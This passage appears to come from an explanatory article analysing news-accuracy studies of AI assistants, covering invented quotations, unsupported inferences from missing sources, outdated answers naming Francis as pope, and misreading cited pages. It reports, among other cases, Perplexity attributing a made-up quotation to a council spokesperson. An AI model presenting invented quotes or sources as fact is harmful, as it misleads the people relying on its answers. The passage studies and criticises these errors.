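None of these studies examined the assistants' training data, so any link to sparse data has to be inferred from the form of the error. Invented court cases, web links and quotations are the strongest candidates for such a link. When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, the assistant quoted a city council spokesperson, but the BBC could not find the words in the cited article or anywhere else. The exact wording of a council's statement about a strike is hard to infer, even though such statements are easy to imitate.

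Other errors came from treating missing information as evidence. Perplexity found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. It also stated that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it. Neither inference was supported, and Perplexity should have reported that the source or the law did not settle the question.

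Outdated answers have a different cause from errors about obscure subjects. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one test, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Much has been written about Francis, but the models' training data probably ended before his death, and their answer had been correct for twelve years. A search could have corrected it, but Copilot gave the date of his death and still called him the current pope.

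Assistants made some errors even when they had a document with the right information. Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for the two countries' failure to stop fentanyl trafficking. More training data about tariffs might have made this mistake less likely, but the answer was already in the source.

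Full Fact's finding about the four UK nations is harder to classify. England has most of the UK's population, so its rules may appear far more often in a model's training data, and the model may have applied them to the other nations. The model may equally have found the right rules but left out the exceptions to keep the answer short.

The main questions in the news study were about some of the most widely reported stories in the world, so rare subjects can't explain most of the problems it found. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Many reports gave the death toll, but the number kept changing, so the assistants had to work out which report was the latest.
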